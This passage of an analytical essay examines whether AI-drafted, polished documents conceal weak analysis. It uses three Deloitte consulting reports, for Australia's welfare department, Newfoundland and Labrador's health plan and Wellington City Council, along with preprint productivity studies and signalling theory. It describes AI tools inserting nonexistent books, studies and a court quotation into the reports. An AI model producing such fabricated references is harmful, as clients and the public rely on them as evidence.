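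Commissioned reports give some evidence on the claim about writers. Governments often hire consultants because they lack the time or expertise to do the analysis themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check the result.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to find out whether the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments worked as intended. Deloitte's report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). It cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five pages, and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

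In a September 2025 letter, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte admitted that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool just before delivering the report. They used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the tools had caused errors in the citations. The firm had trained its staff to check all output against the sources, but their review caught only some of the errors.

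By this account, the analysis came first and the errors entered at the last step. That is plausible for some of them. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, and another citation gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. But in an enquiry to the department, a journalist made a more serious complaint, that the report had used Carney's article to support a point about modular software design, when the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Either a tool filling in footnotes or a writer who hadn't read the article could have made that mistake, and the published letters don't show which did.

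The department wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis, and asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte replied that a review directed by its chief risk officer had left the findings and recommendations unchanged. The department later took the same position in public. Accounting Times quotes a spokesperson saying "the substance of the independent review is retained".

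Deloitte may well be right about findings that came from examining the system's code, since those don't depend on law articles. The legal arguments are harder to judge, because in its letter the firm lists the kinds of correction it made but doesn't explain why each finding still stands.

The department also complained that nobody had told it that AI was the cause. When Deloitte issued the corrected report, its letter described a new disclosure about a different use of AI, in software that the department had approved for analysing code. The letter mentions no disclosure of the tools that had handled the citations, so a reader who used the letter to decide what to check would have checked the wrong things first.

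### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan by Deloitte for dealing with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million, and CTV News reports that it was meant to guide ten years of hiring. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that don't exist or that nobody could find.

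Two of the citations supported claims about money. The plan stated that incentives to keep staff cost less in the long run than recruiting and training new staff, and cited a study of rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, one of the study's supposed authors, told The Independent that the team never did such an analysis and never had the financial data for it. The plan also stated that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was listed as an author on the paper cited for that claim, said the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

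A third citation was used to support the claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the society that owns the journal confirmed that it never published the cited article.

Deloitte Canada told Fortune that "AI was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Any wider use remains an allegation. The firm stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations.

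The false citations do more damage here than in the Australian report, at least for the two claims about cost. If Deloitte's analysts calculated that retention is cheaper than recruitment, they could publish the calculation. If they took the claim from a study, they should be able to cite it. Replacing the false reference with a real one would give readers some support for the claim, but it wouldn't show that the analysts had evidence for it when they wrote the report. The claim about respiratory therapists matters less because it is uncontroversial and probably didn't affect any recommendation.

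Nobody outside Deloitte and its client has examined how the errors arose. FIPA, a Canadian privacy and access-to-information group, says the provincial watchdog for accounting firms will not investigate. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails show Deloitte helped the government write its response to The Independent's findings.

### The Wellington staffing report

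The numbers in a third Deloitte report are in dispute. Wellington City Council in New Zealand paid NZ$435,000 for the report, a review of its staffing and processes. RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) describes the report's claim that the council could save tens of millions of dollars, partly by reducing staff.

Wong (2026) reports in *Mayor* that the review had counted some employees twice, by adding them to vacant roles, and had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union. A council paper from August 2026 found that Deloitte had also counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and had treated any job with "project" in its title as a duplicate. The paper found that the report overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million, and called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed". It gave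 284 as a more accurate number, but did not adjust for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

In September the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI", but didn't say which parts or how he knew. Deloitte had said the week before that it uses AI tools where appropriate, that a person must sign off all analysis and conclusions, and that the report's conclusions reflect its staff's work. It has not confirmed that AI wrote any of the report, so Little's claim is unproven.

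The errors in the Wellington report don't show whether a person or a model made them, since people double-count in spreadsheets and a model could do the same. The case does show that faulty analysis and false references can occur separately. A reviewer who traced every citation might have found nothing wrong, but one who compared the staff list with the council's payroll would have had a good chance of finding the double-counting.

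All three reports came from one firm and are known because somebody looked for errors, so they can't show how common such problems are. They also can't show that consultants do less analysis than before. To test that, someone would have to compare similar reports from before and after the firms adopted these tools, ideally without knowing which were which.

### Where the saved time goes

A firm that drafts faster could spend the hours it saves on checking. If it does, the document might have more analysis behind it than one that a tired person finished by hand on the day of the deadline.

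Kusumegi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing authors who began to show signs of using a model with similar authors who didn't. The first group's output rose by 36% in the archive that covers physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% in biology, and by 60% in the social sciences, law and humanities. At least some of the saved time therefore seems to have gone into writing more papers.

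This doesn't prove that each paper got less analysis. If authors worked the same total hours, a 36% rise in output means about 27% less time per paper (1 − 1/1.36), and a 60% rise means about 37% less. If writing used to take a third of the time and a model did most of it, authors could have achieved the 36% rise without cutting their analysis. But they would have had time for extra checking only if the model saved more than 27% of the time on each paper.

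The calculation is rough because the researchers counted papers and did not measure the hours spent on them. Papers also usually have several authors, and people may have adopted the tools when they were already becoming more productive for other reasons. The detection method also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text.

The estimated 50% saving in drafting time for the Idaho reactor chapter also doesn't show how the saved time would be used. In its letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte gave efficiency and quality as its reasons for using AI in the Australian review, but didn't say how many hours the tools saved or how many went into checking. A firm could publish both numbers to show that it had put the savings into checking.

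Whether polished text replaces checked analysis probably depends more on incentives than on the technology. A consultant on a fixed fee earns the same if a job takes less time, and a researcher gets more credit for two papers than for one that took twice as long to check. An operator who will live next to their own reactor has more reason to spend time on the analysis.

### People who write badly but think well

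Using polish as a signal was always unfair to people who did the analysis but wrote badly. In the worked example, this describes six of the 100 applicants. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have given each of them only a 16% chance of having done the analysis, because 32 of the 38 unpolished applications had none behind them. With a model, those six could submit polished documents, and the reader would give them the same 60% chance as everyone else. The 54 who did the analysis and wrote well would fall from 87% to 60%.

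The preprint data are consistent with such a gain. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' language backgrounds from their names and institutions. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, adopting a model was associated with a 43% to 89% increase in output, depending on the archive. For authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. People who find writing in English hardest seem to have gained most.

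More papers do not guarantee fairer judgements, however, and the gain may not last. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge by the prose may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. That would hurt many of the people who gained. Relying on these signals may not help editors much either. Galdin and Silbert estimate that on Freelancer.com, visible characteristics such as a worker's ratings explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that the proposals had revealed.

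People who benefit from language models' help in writing fluent high-stakes documents include unrepresented litigants, and engineers and doctors who work in a second language. A reviewer who distrusted all fluent text would deny them that benefit without learning anything about their analysis.

### Poor analysis before language models

Good writing was not strong evidence of ability even before language models. In the market that Galdin and Silbert studied, the estimated correlation between the quality of a proposal and the worker's ability was 0.55, which means that proposals accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. Proposals were still much better evidence than the alternatives available to employers, but anyone who treated a good proposal as proof of ability would often have been wrong.

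The same was presumably true of consultants' reports, whose clients have long paid for professional writing and layout. A large firm could always afford to make weak analysis look good. Now that language models make polished text easy to produce, the change is greatest for readers of documents from those who couldn't previously produce it, such as small companies and people without lawyers, and smallest for readers of consultants' reports.

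Spence's theory also suggests that polish could be replaced by a signal that is much easier to produce for someone who did the analysis. An analyst who read a study can quickly supply the passage that supports a claim, and one who calculated a cost can send the spreadsheet. A model can produce a convincing spreadsheet too, but a reviewer can check a spreadsheet against the payroll or the original data, and can't check good prose that way. Deloitte could have provided such a calculation for the claim that retaining nurses is cheaper than recruiting them, if its analysts had made one.
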